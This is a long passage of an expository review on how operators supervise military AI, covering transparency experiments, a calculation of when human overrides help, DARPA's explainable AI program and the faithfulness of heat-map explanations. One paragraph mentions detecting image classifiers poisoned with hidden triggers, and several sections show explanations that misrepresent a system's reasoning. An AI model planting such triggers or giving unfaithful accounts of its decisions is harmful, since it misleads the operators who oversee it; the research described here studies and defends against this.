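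Adding the age of the information undid most of the gain (p = 0.016 for the difference between the two groups that saw reasons). Wright and colleagues think the age made the situation ambiguous and that unsure participants deferred to the agent. A report from four hours ago might be stale, but the screen didn't show how quickly such reports go out of date. Responses apparently varied, with some people knowing how to use the age and others no longer checking. Twelve participants in the experiment made all 18 decisions correctly, and half of them were in the group that saw the age of the information. The two groups that saw reasons did not differ significantly in overall correct decisions.

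The group that made the best decisions trusted RoboLeader least. Its members trusted it significantly less than those who also saw the age of the information (p = 0.029), though an overall test found no reliable difference among the three groups. They also found the system less usable. Some distrust is appropriate when an agent is wrong a third of the time, so this looks like better calibration. A designer who compared RoboLeader's two displays with reasons on trust alone would have chosen the worse one. In the IMPACT experiment of 2016, by contrast, trust and performance rose together.

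In the second experiment, reasons made no significant difference to any of the decisions. Participants could already see dangers on both routes, and even those without reasons accepted only one wrong recommendation in six. Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm done by confusing reasons. But participants also rejected about three in ten of the right recommendations, compared with fewer than one in ten in the first experiment, and made fewer correct decisions overall. A fall in complacency is therefore not enough to establish that operators have become better judges. The two experiments used different people, and the second gave them more conflicting information to weigh, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the fuller map.

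Operators may accept a wrong recommendation because they fail to check it or because they check it and misjudge. Wright and colleagues tried to tell the two apart by timing decisions. In the second experiment, participants who saw reasons took 14.4 seconds over wrong acceptances and 11.3 seconds over correct rejections. The researchers took this as a sign that participants had checked and misjudged, although the difference was not significant. People with a smaller working memory also accepted more wrong recommendations. A display that encourages operators to think harder would do little for those who already check recommendations but misjudge them.

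The reasons did not measurably increase overall workload in either experiment. In the second, participants who saw no reasons had wider pupils, which may mean they were working harder. The reasons also did not reduce the number of hostile figures that participants spotted. However, the simulation paused after a participant acknowledged a recommendation until they decided. A real convoy would keep moving towards a possible bomb during that time, so the extra second or two of reading in the second experiment could matter more in the field than in the laboratory.

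### Newer experiments and the pull towards agreement

An early report by DST Group, Australia's defence research agency, found only five experiments comparing levels of transparency. Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) and Sargent and colleagues (2023) have since reviewed a larger literature. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, summarise these reviews as showing that transparency can help people use automated advice more accurately, without slowing them down or adding to their workload. Accurate use includes both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and recent experiments with uncrewed vehicles suggest that most of the gain is in accepting good advice.

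In their own experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions. For each mission they chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them. The screen showed the weight of each quality as a percentage, and symbols on a map marked conditions, such as rain, that could change a vehicle's scores. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the software had been right.

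For half the missions, the display showed only how the software ranked the importance of the three qualities. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the software rated higher on each quality, with bar graphs of its calculations and the conditions it had included. The graphs made the software's mistakes visible. If it had left out rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing, and if it had miscalculated the rain's effect, the graph showed the wrong number.

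With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the right recommendations but did not reject more of the wrong ones. The gain in correct acceptances was 0.70 standard deviations among those who saw no confidence ratings and 0.57 among those who did. Participants' sensitivity improved, but they also leaned further towards agreeing with the software. They decided faster, reported less workload and gave higher ratings for trust and usability, so the display was a success by nearly every usual measure.

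To catch an error, participants had to compare the map with the graph and notice, for example, that a symbol was missing. That takes more effort than glancing at a graph that seems to support the recommendation. The graph also contained harmless mistakes in a tenth of the missions where the advice was right. The researchers added these so that participants couldn't reject the advice whenever they spotted a flaw. Participants had to work out whether the flaw changed the answer, which is closer to real supervision but harder.

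Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report that two of their group's earlier experiments also found a growing bias towards agreement, and that the benefits came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* reports one of these experiments, on time pressure, which can make people use a decision aid less accurately and find the work harder. Transparency still made participants more accurate overall and did not change how hard they found the work.

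In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, participants given more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. Chen takes this as a sign that showing predicted outcomes can lead people to trust an unreliable agent too much. A forecast of arrival times and fuel use may make a bad plan look carefully worked out.

How often the machine errs also affects whether people use the information it displays. Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the software was before each set of missions. When it was less reliable, participants tended to reject good advice. Transparency reduced this tendency and helped them reject more of the bad advice. When the software was highly reliable, transparency did not help them catch its errors. Gegoff's team suspected that participants no longer looked closely enough at the display. The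 result is consistent with Endsley's automation conundrum.

One response is to have the software show when its advice needs checking. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the participants also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% or 60%. When confidence was lower, they caught more errors, but they also rejected more good advice and took longer. These effects cancelled out, so the labels brought no overall gain, with or without the fuller display.

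In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft did benefit from similar information. The results probably differ because the pilots' system was right only 25% of the time when it reported low confidence, so a pilot who rejected all such advice would usually be correct. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still better to accept than to reject without checking.

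Another idea is to let operators choose the level of transparency. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this with an uncrewed-vehicle task. Greater transparency again improved accuracy, but choosing the level gave participants no advantage over a fixed setting.

Much of this evidence comes from students, who trained for at most about 90 minutes in the RoboLeader and 2024 experiments. Studies of experts in more realistic tasks, such as navigating ships and manoeuvring soldiers, have generally supported transparency, according to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three full-scale simulator studies with licensed nuclear power crews. Chen cites a comparison of participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey in which transparency changed how often people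 followed a planning agent's recommendations, by amounts that varied with their culture. The Taiwanese participants were more inclined to accept recommendations from an agent that gave no reasons. An army that adopts an ally's display would need to test it again on its own operators.

### When an override helps

The machines in these experiments were wrong between 25% and 37.5% of the time. Suppose instead that the hypothetical machine is wrong 1% of the time, and the operator accepts and rejects advice at the same rates as before.

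| Hypothetical: 99 of 100 recommendations are right | Machine alone | Operator, plain display | Operator, better display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted (of 99) | 99 | 94.1 | 92.1 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Correct outcomes | 99 | 94.5 | 92.7 |

The operator now does worse than the machine alone, and the better display makes the result even worse. For every error the operator could catch, there are 99 correct recommendations they could wrongly reject. Even an operator who caught every error would do worse than the machine alone if they rejected more than one in 99 correct recommendations.

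If the machine is right with probability *p*, and the operator accepts a share *h* of its right advice and rejects a share *r* of its wrong advice, then overrides add an average of *r*(1 − *p*) correct outcomes per decision and lose (1 − *h*)*p*. Overrides therefore help when *p* is below *r* / (*r* + 1 − *h*). This threshold is about 89% for the operator with the plain display and 90% with the better one.

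The RoboLeader results give similar limits. In the first experiment, participants who saw reasons would have improved on any machine that was right less than about 90% of the time, if they had kept accepting good and bad advice at the same rates. In the second experiment, where participants rejected far more good advice, the limit for the group that saw reasons was about 73%. They beat RoboLeader only because it was right two thirds of the time. Tests on an unreliable machine can therefore make human supervision look more valuable than it would be with a better one.

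Real operators who work with a machine that is right 99% of the time will probably come to accept almost all of its advice, as Gegoff's results suggest. This removes most of the needless rejections, but also most of the chance of catching an error. The human and machine together then perform about as well as the machine alone, with the human nominally approving each decision.

Counting outcomes also treats every mistake as equally serious. With the better display and a machine that is 99% right, the operator rejects about 6.9 good plans in every 100 recommendations and stops 0.65 bad ones. The operator's review is still worthwhile if letting a bad plan through does more than about 11 times as much harm as blocking a good one. The ratio could easily be that high when a wrong recommendation means attacking a civilian house and a needless rejection means waiting for another drone pass. It may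 be lower when a ship is defending itself against an incoming missile, because a needless rejection could sink the ship.

Overrides also improve results more when operators reserve them for cases where they have information the machine lacks. IMPACT and RoboLeader both gave participants such information. Suppose the operator has new intelligence about four of the 100 recommendations, including the wrong one, and accepts the other 96 without review. The machine is right on only three of those four. At the better display's rates, the total comes to 99.4 correct outcomes, compared with 99 for the machine alone. If the wrong recommendation is among the 96 instead, the total falls to 98.7, which is worse than the machine alone.

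## DARPA's program to explain the decisions of learned systems

In the experiments with the squad robot, IMPACT and RoboLeader, the designers already had the reasons they put on the screen, but a deep neural network doesn't supply such reasons. In 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, began planning a program to make learned systems produce explanations that a soldier or an analyst could use. DARPA called for proposals in August 2016, and the research ran from May 2017 until 2021. Eleven teams led by universities and companies built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

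### The operator's questions

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016), the program's first manager, gave prospective contractors six questions that a user might ask a learned system. Two of them, "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", concern a single decision. The other four are about when the system succeeds, when it fails, when the user can trust it and how to correct an error. These four concern the system's behaviour across many situations, so a good explanation of one decision may not answer them. For example, an operator could learn exactly why a drone flew round a ridge and still not know whether it can operate safely in fog.

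*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the two test areas DARPA chose. One was the analysis of intelligence data. Software searches video, images and text for events of interest, such as two trucks loading, and an analyst decides which of the flagged events to report and which to pursue. The software often raises false alarms, so the analyst needs to know why it flagged each event.

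The other area was autonomous missions. An operator sends out a simulated drone whose software was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions earn or lose points. After the mission, the system explains what it did, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next. Gunning asked for explanations of high-level decisions but not of motor control.

The operator in DARPA's program reviews a finished mission and can take an hour over it, whereas the SAT displays serve a soldier who has seconds to decide whether to intervene. If explanations help DARPA's operator, that is evidence that they help people choose when to use a machine, but only weak evidence that they help people supervise one while it runs.

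### Three ways to produce an explanation

DARPA expected its teams to follow three technical strategies. One, which it called deep explanation, changes a neural network, or adds to it, so that it learns features a person can recognise. Raytheon BBN's team used this approach to answer questions about pictures, matching units inside the network with concepts such as "wheel" and "handlebars". When the network identifies a bicycle, the software finds the most active of these units and uses them to write a sentence saying that the object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. It also highlights the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer, retrieves similar pictures from the training data, and gives reasons for ruling out other answers.

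The explanation's accuracy depends on how well the units match the concepts. If the "wheel" unit also responds to round road signs, the explanation may cite a wheel that isn't there. Another version of the strategy trains a second network to write the explanation without identifying the features the original network used, which makes it even harder to know whether the explanation is true.

The second strategy is to build a model that people can interpret from the start. The team led by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) represented a scene as a graph of its parts and how they relate in space, time and cause. For the loading trucks, the graph might have "loading" at the top and, below it, two trucks, three people and some crates moving from one truck to the other. To explain its conclusion, the software shows the relevant piece of the graph and its confidence in each part. The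 analyst can then see that the conclusion depends on the crates and check them in the video again. But UCLA's system still used neural networks to recognise the objects at the bottom of the graph, and the graph does not explain why a network identified an object as a crate.

Model induction, the third strategy, fits a simpler model to the opaque system's behaviour without changing the system itself. Charles River Analytics, a research company, used this strategy in a method called CAMEL. Its researchers choose concepts that the user understands, change one while holding everything else fixed, and record whether the system's output changes. After many such experiments, they fit a causal model that links the concepts to the output and can answer "what if" questions.

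*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the method with a camera system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that the system would have detected the pedestrian in brighter clothing. The system's inputs are pixels, not clothing, so the causal model has to link the two. It usually supplies too many links, because many different changes would have altered the output. The researchers compare this to explaining why some flowers died. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people mention only the gardener. Druce and colleagues found no general way to automate the choice of which cause to mention.

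Model induction works with whatever system currently performs best, which makes it attractive to an army that has already bought a system. But *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that its explanations inherently differ from how the system operates. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises LIME, a popular tool that fits a simple model around a single output, for blurring correlation and causation, and adds that explanation tools can highlight variables with no statistical relationship to the outcome.

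### Explaining a learned policy to 124 people

Oregon State University's team tested explanations of a learned policy, the rule by which a trained agent picks its actions. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a simple war game in which the agent controlled a tank. At each decision, the agent had to attack an object in one of the four quadrants around the tank. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends.

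An agent of this kind learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), its estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and picks the action with the highest value. The estimate is a single number, so it shows which action the agent ranks highest but not what the ranking rests on. The researchers divided the rewards into six types, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one, and trained a separate network to predict each. The agent then added up the predictions:

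*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + *Q*₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*₆(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the agent predicts that attacking the upper left quadrant will earn +120 points from damaging enemies and −30 from harming friends, and that attacking the lower right will earn +70 and −5. The totals are 90 and 65, so it attacks the upper left. If the four numbers are shown as bars, the user can see that the agent accepted more expected harm to friends in return for more expected damage to enemies. The agent uses these same numbers to choose, so the explanation doesn't rely on a fitted approximation of its decision. However, the bars don't explain why a network predicted 120.

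The team used saliency maps, which mark the parts of the input that most affect a prediction. The software altered one property of an object, for example by switching it from friend to enemy or changing its health by 30%, and measured how much each prediction changed. Brighter colours marked larger effects.

The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, saw the bars, the maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions they predicted the agent's next move, then saw the move and any explanation their group received. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

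People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars improved descriptions (p = 0.012), but the maps' effect was not significant (p = 0.086). Eight people, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates. It predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. It had sometimes attacked friends at random during training, and its estimates still included those accidents.

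No explanation consistently helped participants predict the agent's decisions, however, and no group improved with practice. At the fourth decision, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank. At three other decisions, participants with both explanations predicted worst and those with none predicted best. One participant with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

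The gap between describing an agent's behaviour and predicting it matters to an operator deciding which missions to delegate. A participant could earn a quarter of the basic description score by saying that the agent tried to maximise its points, which the bars make fairly plain. To predict its next move, participants had to know how the agent would weigh the particular objects in front of it, and the explanations did not reliably help with that.

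### An agent with nothing to explain

Charles River Analytics began with Amidar, an Atari game in which the player collects points by moving along the lines of a board while avoiding enemies. The company's agent completed most or all of the first level and seemed to play cleverly, turning into a side street just before an enemy reached it. The researchers hoped to explain such moves by showing that the agent would have kept going if the enemy had not been there, but their software could not produce a sensible explanation.

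After much debugging, Druce and colleagues suspected the agent itself. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere. The agent's score fell sharply in every case. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met in training and had learned no general rule about enemies. The researchers compare the agent to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and can't say what he would have done in a different play.

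Explaining the agent's play as dodging enemies would have been worse than giving no explanation, because it would have encouraged an operator to use the agent in situations it could not handle. The search for an explanation revealed a weakness that the game score had hidden. In another game, the team found that varied training helped. After training on 10,000 variants, the type of algorithm used for the Amidar agent coped with about 80% of new variants, and a different algorithm coped with about 90%.

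The company also tried to show users when the Amidar agent was out of its depth. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a display with two measures. One was the gap between the reward the agent predicted and the reward it went on to receive. The other was the distance from the current situation to the most similar one in training:

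distance(*s*) = min ‖*F*(*s*\*) − *F*(*s*)‖²

Here *s* is the current situation, *s*\* ranges over the situations in the training data, and *F* is the network's internal representation of a situation, taken from its second-to-last layer. A large distance warns the user that the current situation is unlike those in the training data. The display also showed how the agent would score if the board were slightly different, and summarized the main points in words. The prediction gap could not serve as a live warning because the software had to finish the game before calculating it.

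Eighteen people took part in the study, some with the explanations and some with little more than a video of the game.

| Average result (scale of 1 to 5) | Without explanations | With explanations | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 2.67 | 4.02 | 0.03 |
| Trust | 2.60 | 3.32 | 0.058 |

The paper's abstract describes both increases as significant, but the increase in trust was not. Its p-value is consistent with a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. The increase in acceptance is weak evidence, because the questions asked whether the interface would help someone understand how the agent performs in different conditions, and people who had only a video had little reason to agree. Predicting how the agent would perform was a more useful test, and participants with explanations were barely better at it.

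### Learning to use an explanation

In Charles River's final study, participants played a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II and could hand some of their troops to an AI helper or keep control themselves. This choice gave them a practical reason to understand the helper. The researchers had built failures into it so that it performed poorly in about a third of the attack waves. For example, it might stop fighting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines.

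Participants first played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after studying explanations of its past actions. Druce and colleagues report that the explanations improved both participants' understanding of the helper and their results, and that they found no significant improvement without explanations. Once they understood a failure, some participants not only chose when to use the helper but also moved their own units to lure enemies out of the quadrant that triggered it.

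This is some of the program's better evidence that explanations can improve joint performance, because participants made decisions and the researchers scored the results. Still, the planted failures followed short rules that a causal model could represent exactly. The Amidar agent's failures came from memorised moves, which no such rule would have covered.

Participants also held on to wrong ideas about the helper. Many had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II and expected it to be as reliable as the opponents in commercial games. Some gave up on the helper after a few failures. Others said it was "scared of the big enemies", and some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. The researchers had to walk people through the explanations, ask them to read each one aloud and show them contrasting examples of good and bad play. A soldier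 who receives a new machine with a brief lecture may get much less from the same display.

Oregon State's team similarly came to see explanation as something people have to learn from. It built an agent that plans by searching possible future moves, so the display could show the futures the agent had compared. In a study of 22 people, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, counted remarks about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations. The 11 people who saw the search made 48 such remarks, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw explanations without it.

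The team then used the after-action review, which the US Army developed in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. Participants stated what they thought should happen next, watched the agent play, and described what had happened. They then examined the explanation, said why the agent had acted as it did, and suggested changes. A comparison group saw the same explanations but had no set procedure. Both groups looked for ten flaws in the agent's reasoning.

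People who followed the review procedure filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the other group. Some increase was likely, since the procedure repeatedly asked them to comment on the agent's choices. But they also found a significantly larger share of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports identified real flaws. Both groups had the same explanations, so the gain came from how people worked through them.

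Another team, led by the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), had less success with a task closer to military work. In its simulation, drones carried supplies to field units in the mountains, and users judged which of two drones was better for each mission. The explanations compared the drones' plans, gave reasons for the differences and marked risks on a map. *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) reports that explanations shown after each decision had only a small effect on users' ability to pick the better drone by themselves. The paper suggests showing explanations before the decision instead. That would help with the mission at hand, but users would then depend on the explanation every time, and the original aim was to teach them what each drone could do.

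### Mental models and the scoring of explanations

Psychologists call the "wrong ideas" in the StarCraft study mental models, meaning a person's understanding of how a system works, which they use to anticipate what it will do. The program's psychology team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, described how such models develop. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) says that a user forms a first model from the instructions and then revises it through experience and explanations. A better model should help the user perform the task and rely on the system only when reliance is justified.

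Each link in this chain is a hypothesis, so the program measured each one separately. In the hypothetical examples below, an operator is learning to use a supply drone.

| Measure | What evaluators look for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether users feel that they understand | The operator rates the explanation clear and complete |
| Mental model | Whether users do understand | The operator correctly predicts that the drone will fly round a ridge |
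| Task performance | Whether users do their job better | More supplies reach the right unit |
| Appropriate trust | Whether users know when to rely on the system | The operator sends the drone out in clear weather but not in fog, where it often fails |

DARPA also offered "extra credit" for helping users find and correct the system's errors. In the planned experiments, some participants would see full explanations, others partial ones or none, and another group would use a standard system that could not explain its decisions. Comparing these groups could separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of using a better or worse system.

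Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative. Hoffman and colleagues developed a short questionnaire on whether an explanation is, for example, understandable, complete and useful. They tested it on eight volunteers, who rated good and bad explanations of everyday technologies such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged about 43 and the bad ones 30, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, so the test gives little evidence of how users would rate a fluent explanation that is wrong in a way they can't detect.

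Users can also make worse decisions with explanations they find helpful. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment in which people matched scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Most of those who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods thought the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions.

Understanding the machine does not guarantee good decisions either. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an algorithm that looks for a collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury, by showing radiologists similar scans from its training data. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reports that the radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. A radiologist can therefore have a good mental model of the algorithm and still not know when its answer is wrong.

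### What the program's leaders concluded

In 2021 the program's two successive managers, its chief evaluator and a scientific adviser published *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective on what had succeeded and what had failed (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). They were assessing their own work, but they did report that parts of the plan had not worked out.

DARPA wanted the psychology team to turn theories of explanation into a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. This proved too ambitious, and the team produced descriptive models instead. DARPA also planned to test the systems on common problems, but the managers decided it was more valuable to let the teams explore different ones. The evaluators developed a system for scoring the quality of each team's user study. The program covered a wider range of problems as a result, but nobody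 could compare its methods on the same task to see which worked best. Gunning and colleagues found no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, and they said measuring an explanation's effectiveness still needed much more work.

They credited the program with new techniques, better-designed user studies and a public collection of software, available on the toolkit's website, XAITK. They also found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction.

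About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies, some 10,800 of them without supervision, for instance through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek, the program's second manager, concluded from these studies that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. He also concluded that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

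The Oregon State experiment supports the points about difficulty and effort. For four of its 14 decisions, at least three quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, and for others the fullest explanations hindered participants. Support for Turek's claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong is mixed. Reasons helped RoboLeader's users reject bad advice in one experiment, but the fuller display in Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's experiment did not help users do so.

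The difference may depend on whether the user can check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely enable a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone, and that they help when they let the person verify the recommendation. For example, anyone can follow a route drawn through a maze and see whether it reaches the exit. A highlighted patch on a photograph of a truck shows which part of the image the network relied on, but not whether the truck is military. An intelligence analyst would usually need another source to determine that.

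The program's stronger results came mostly from people examining a system rather than supervising it. Oregon State's participants found more flaws when they reviewed a finished game step by step. Carnegie Mellon University's team helped people detect "poisoned" image classifiers, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger that causes wrong answers. Turek reports that a person using the team's tool performed better than the automated detectors available in September 2020. This task suits a tester, who can try one possible trigger after another before the system goes into service, so the result provides little support for giving the same tool to an operator who has ten seconds to decide.

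Turek also reports that users trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could advise it as well as receive explanations. The University of California, Berkeley, built a system that accepted written rules, and he says the rules also made the car safer. Advice lets a person supply knowledge missing from the training data, much as the revised SAT model would let a soldier correct the squad robot.

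### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and explainability?

DARPA designed the program on the assumption that the most accurate learning methods tend to be the hardest to explain. A graph in Gunning's 2016 presentation showed deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the less accurate but easier to explain end. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple tests, such as whether an object is flying above a certain speed, so a person can follow each step. The graph, which Gunning labelled "notional", illustrated an expectation and was not based on measurements.

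Some of the program's own results went against that expectation. Berkeley's Guided Zoom uses an explanation method to find the part of a picture that supports each likely answer, then compares that evidence with the evidence the network relied on in training. If the network identifies an aircraft model by its tail, but recognised that model by its engines in training, the software can switch to another answer. Turek gives the results for pictures of closely similar types.

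| Correct answers | Standard network | Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

For aircraft, the method removed about one error in nine. Gunning and colleagues suggest a more general reason for such gains. Training a system to produce explanations gives it additional guidance about what to learn, which can improve its internal representations. They say this may not hold in every case.

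Guided Zoom shows that an explanation method can make a network more accurate. The network remains opaque, however, so the result does not show that a fully readable model would do as well. Whether it would depends heavily on the data. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* discusses a powerful class of readable models called GA²Ms, which add up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features. An engineer can plot each contribution and see, for instance, how an object's speed and height together affect its threat score. This works when each input means something by itself, as radar measurements of speed and height do. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a sum of contributions from pixels would be neither readable nor accurate. Armies can therefore choose between readable models and opaque networks for some systems, but they have much less choice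 for recognising vehicles in photographs.

The graph also omits the conditions under which accuracy was measured. The Amidar agent would have scored well on the board it trained on and badly on a slightly different one. An agent that had learned a general rule for avoiding enemies would have been more dependable and easier to explain. Accuracy measured under familiar conditions can therefore overstate the advantage of an opaque model.

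Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI could produce better results with a human partner than a more capable one whose failures the partner can't foresee. This matters when a person can choose whether to use the machine or step in. An operator's understanding helps much less with a missile defence system that has to fire before anyone can intervene.

### Systems that report their own competence

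DARPA had already taken another approach to the question "When do you fail?" In January 2019, it announced Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), a program to develop systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it to their human partners (DARPA, 2019). Existing systems could not warn people when a change in weather or lighting made them less competent. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, they also could not tell users how complete their training was for a task or how likely they were to succeed under particular conditions.

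A competence report can be useful even if nobody knows why the system produced a given output. The squad robot might report that it succeeds on nine of ten dry tracks but only six of ten muddy ones, and the soldier could then keep it off the mud. The report has to be accurate, though, and a system is likely to be worst at judging its competence in conditions its training did not cover. Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software* reports that the first release of BAE Systems' MindfuL software could detect when a learned system entered an environment it had not trained for. Charles River Analytics developed a robot-navigation agent that learns its own strengths and weaknesses and communicates them to people.

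At least part of CAML has ended. The Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* records that a $135,030 grant under the program ended in November 2022.

DARPA's 2026 program, CLARA, returns to building systems that are understandable from the start. Granted AI (2026) describes its premise as a choice between machine learning, which is fast but opaque, and automated reasoning, which is transparent but slow. Automated reasoning derives conclusions from explicit facts and rules, so a person can follow the steps. CLARA aims to combine the two, and DARPA's *CLARA FAQ* (2026) confirms that teams may apply the combination to robots. Proposals were due on April 10, 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. Awards are worth up to $2 million over 24 months,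 so full results are unlikely before 2028. Teams will have to show that their methods scale to large problems, where older reasoning systems failed. Those systems could list every step of an inference but were too brittle for real-world conditions.

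## Whether an explanation matches what the system did

DARPA's program scored explanations by their effect on the people who used them. An explanation can score well and still misrepresent how the system reached its answer. Such an explanation is plausible but not faithful. A reader can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but judging faithfulness usually takes experiments on the system.

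### The gun barrel and the bank of earth

Suppose an army trains a neural network to pick out hostile vehicles in drone pictures. In most of the training pictures of enemy tanks, the tank sits behind a bank of earth, while the other vehicles are mostly on roads. The network learns to rely on the bank. Given a new picture of a tank behind a bank, it outputs "hostile" with a score of 0.94. The software adds a heat map, which is a copy of the picture with the supposedly important areas in bright colours. The brightest area is the gun barrel, and the caption reads "Hostile: gun barrel visible".

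The label is right, and a soldier might well have given the same reason. An engineer could discover that the reason is false by editing the picture and rerunning the network.

| Hypothetical picture | Score for "hostile" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 |
| Gun barrel painted out | 0.92 |
| Bank of earth replaced with road | 0.21 |

If the barrel had produced the label, painting it out of the picture would have lowered the score sharply. The test is imperfect because the score may change only because the edited picture is unlike anything in the training data. But it checks the explanation against the network's behaviour, which an operator with a few seconds can't do.

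Now the drone photographs a farm lorry with a folded crane, parked beside an irrigation bank. The network outputs "hostile", the heat map highlights the crane, and the sentence again cites a gun barrel. The operator has only a few seconds and spends them looking at the crane, which could pass for a barrel in a grainy picture, so the check seems to confirm the label. Without the explanation, the operator might have looked over the whole vehicle and noticed the flat bed and the wheels. An explanation can therefore be worse than none when it draws the operator's attention to the wrong evidence.

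After seeing fifty heat maps with bright gun barrels, a commander could make the larger mistake of concluding that the network recognises guns and approving it for use in a town. The network will miss many tanks there because they stand on paved streets. A commander who had seen no explanations would have more reason to ask for test results from towns.

An unfaithful explanation can still help with a single decision. If the operator can clearly see a gun barrel where the heat map points, the vehicle is armed, even if the network relied on something else. Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the stated reason independently, or uses it to predict how the system will behave in other situations.

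### Sanity checks on heat maps

Many heat-map methods start from the gradient. If *S* is the network's score for a label and *xᵢ* is the value of one pixel, a basic gradient map shows the size of ∂*S*/∂*xᵢ*, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. The result is often a scatter of dots, so researchers developed variants that give cleaner pictures. One variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value.

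Researchers often relied on visual appeal when developing saliency methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that this can mislead and proposed tests that work even when nobody knows the right explanation.

In one test, the researchers erase what the network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. A heat map that explains the network should change noticeably as they do this. In the other test, they train a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a zero may be labeled "seven". That network cannot learn what a zero looks like, so its heat maps should not pick out the features that distinguish a zero from other digits.

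Several popular methods failed. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the gradient × input map for a picture of a bird still shows the bird's outline after the randomisation. This happens because multiplying by the pixel values puts the original picture back into the map. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero even though the network had been trained on shuffled labels and did no better than guessing.

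Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to edge detection, which finds outlines in a picture without any training data or model. The heat map of the tank could go wrong in this way. A gun barrel has longer, sharper edges than a bank of earth, so a map that mainly traces edges would highlight the barrel even if the network had used the bank of earth.

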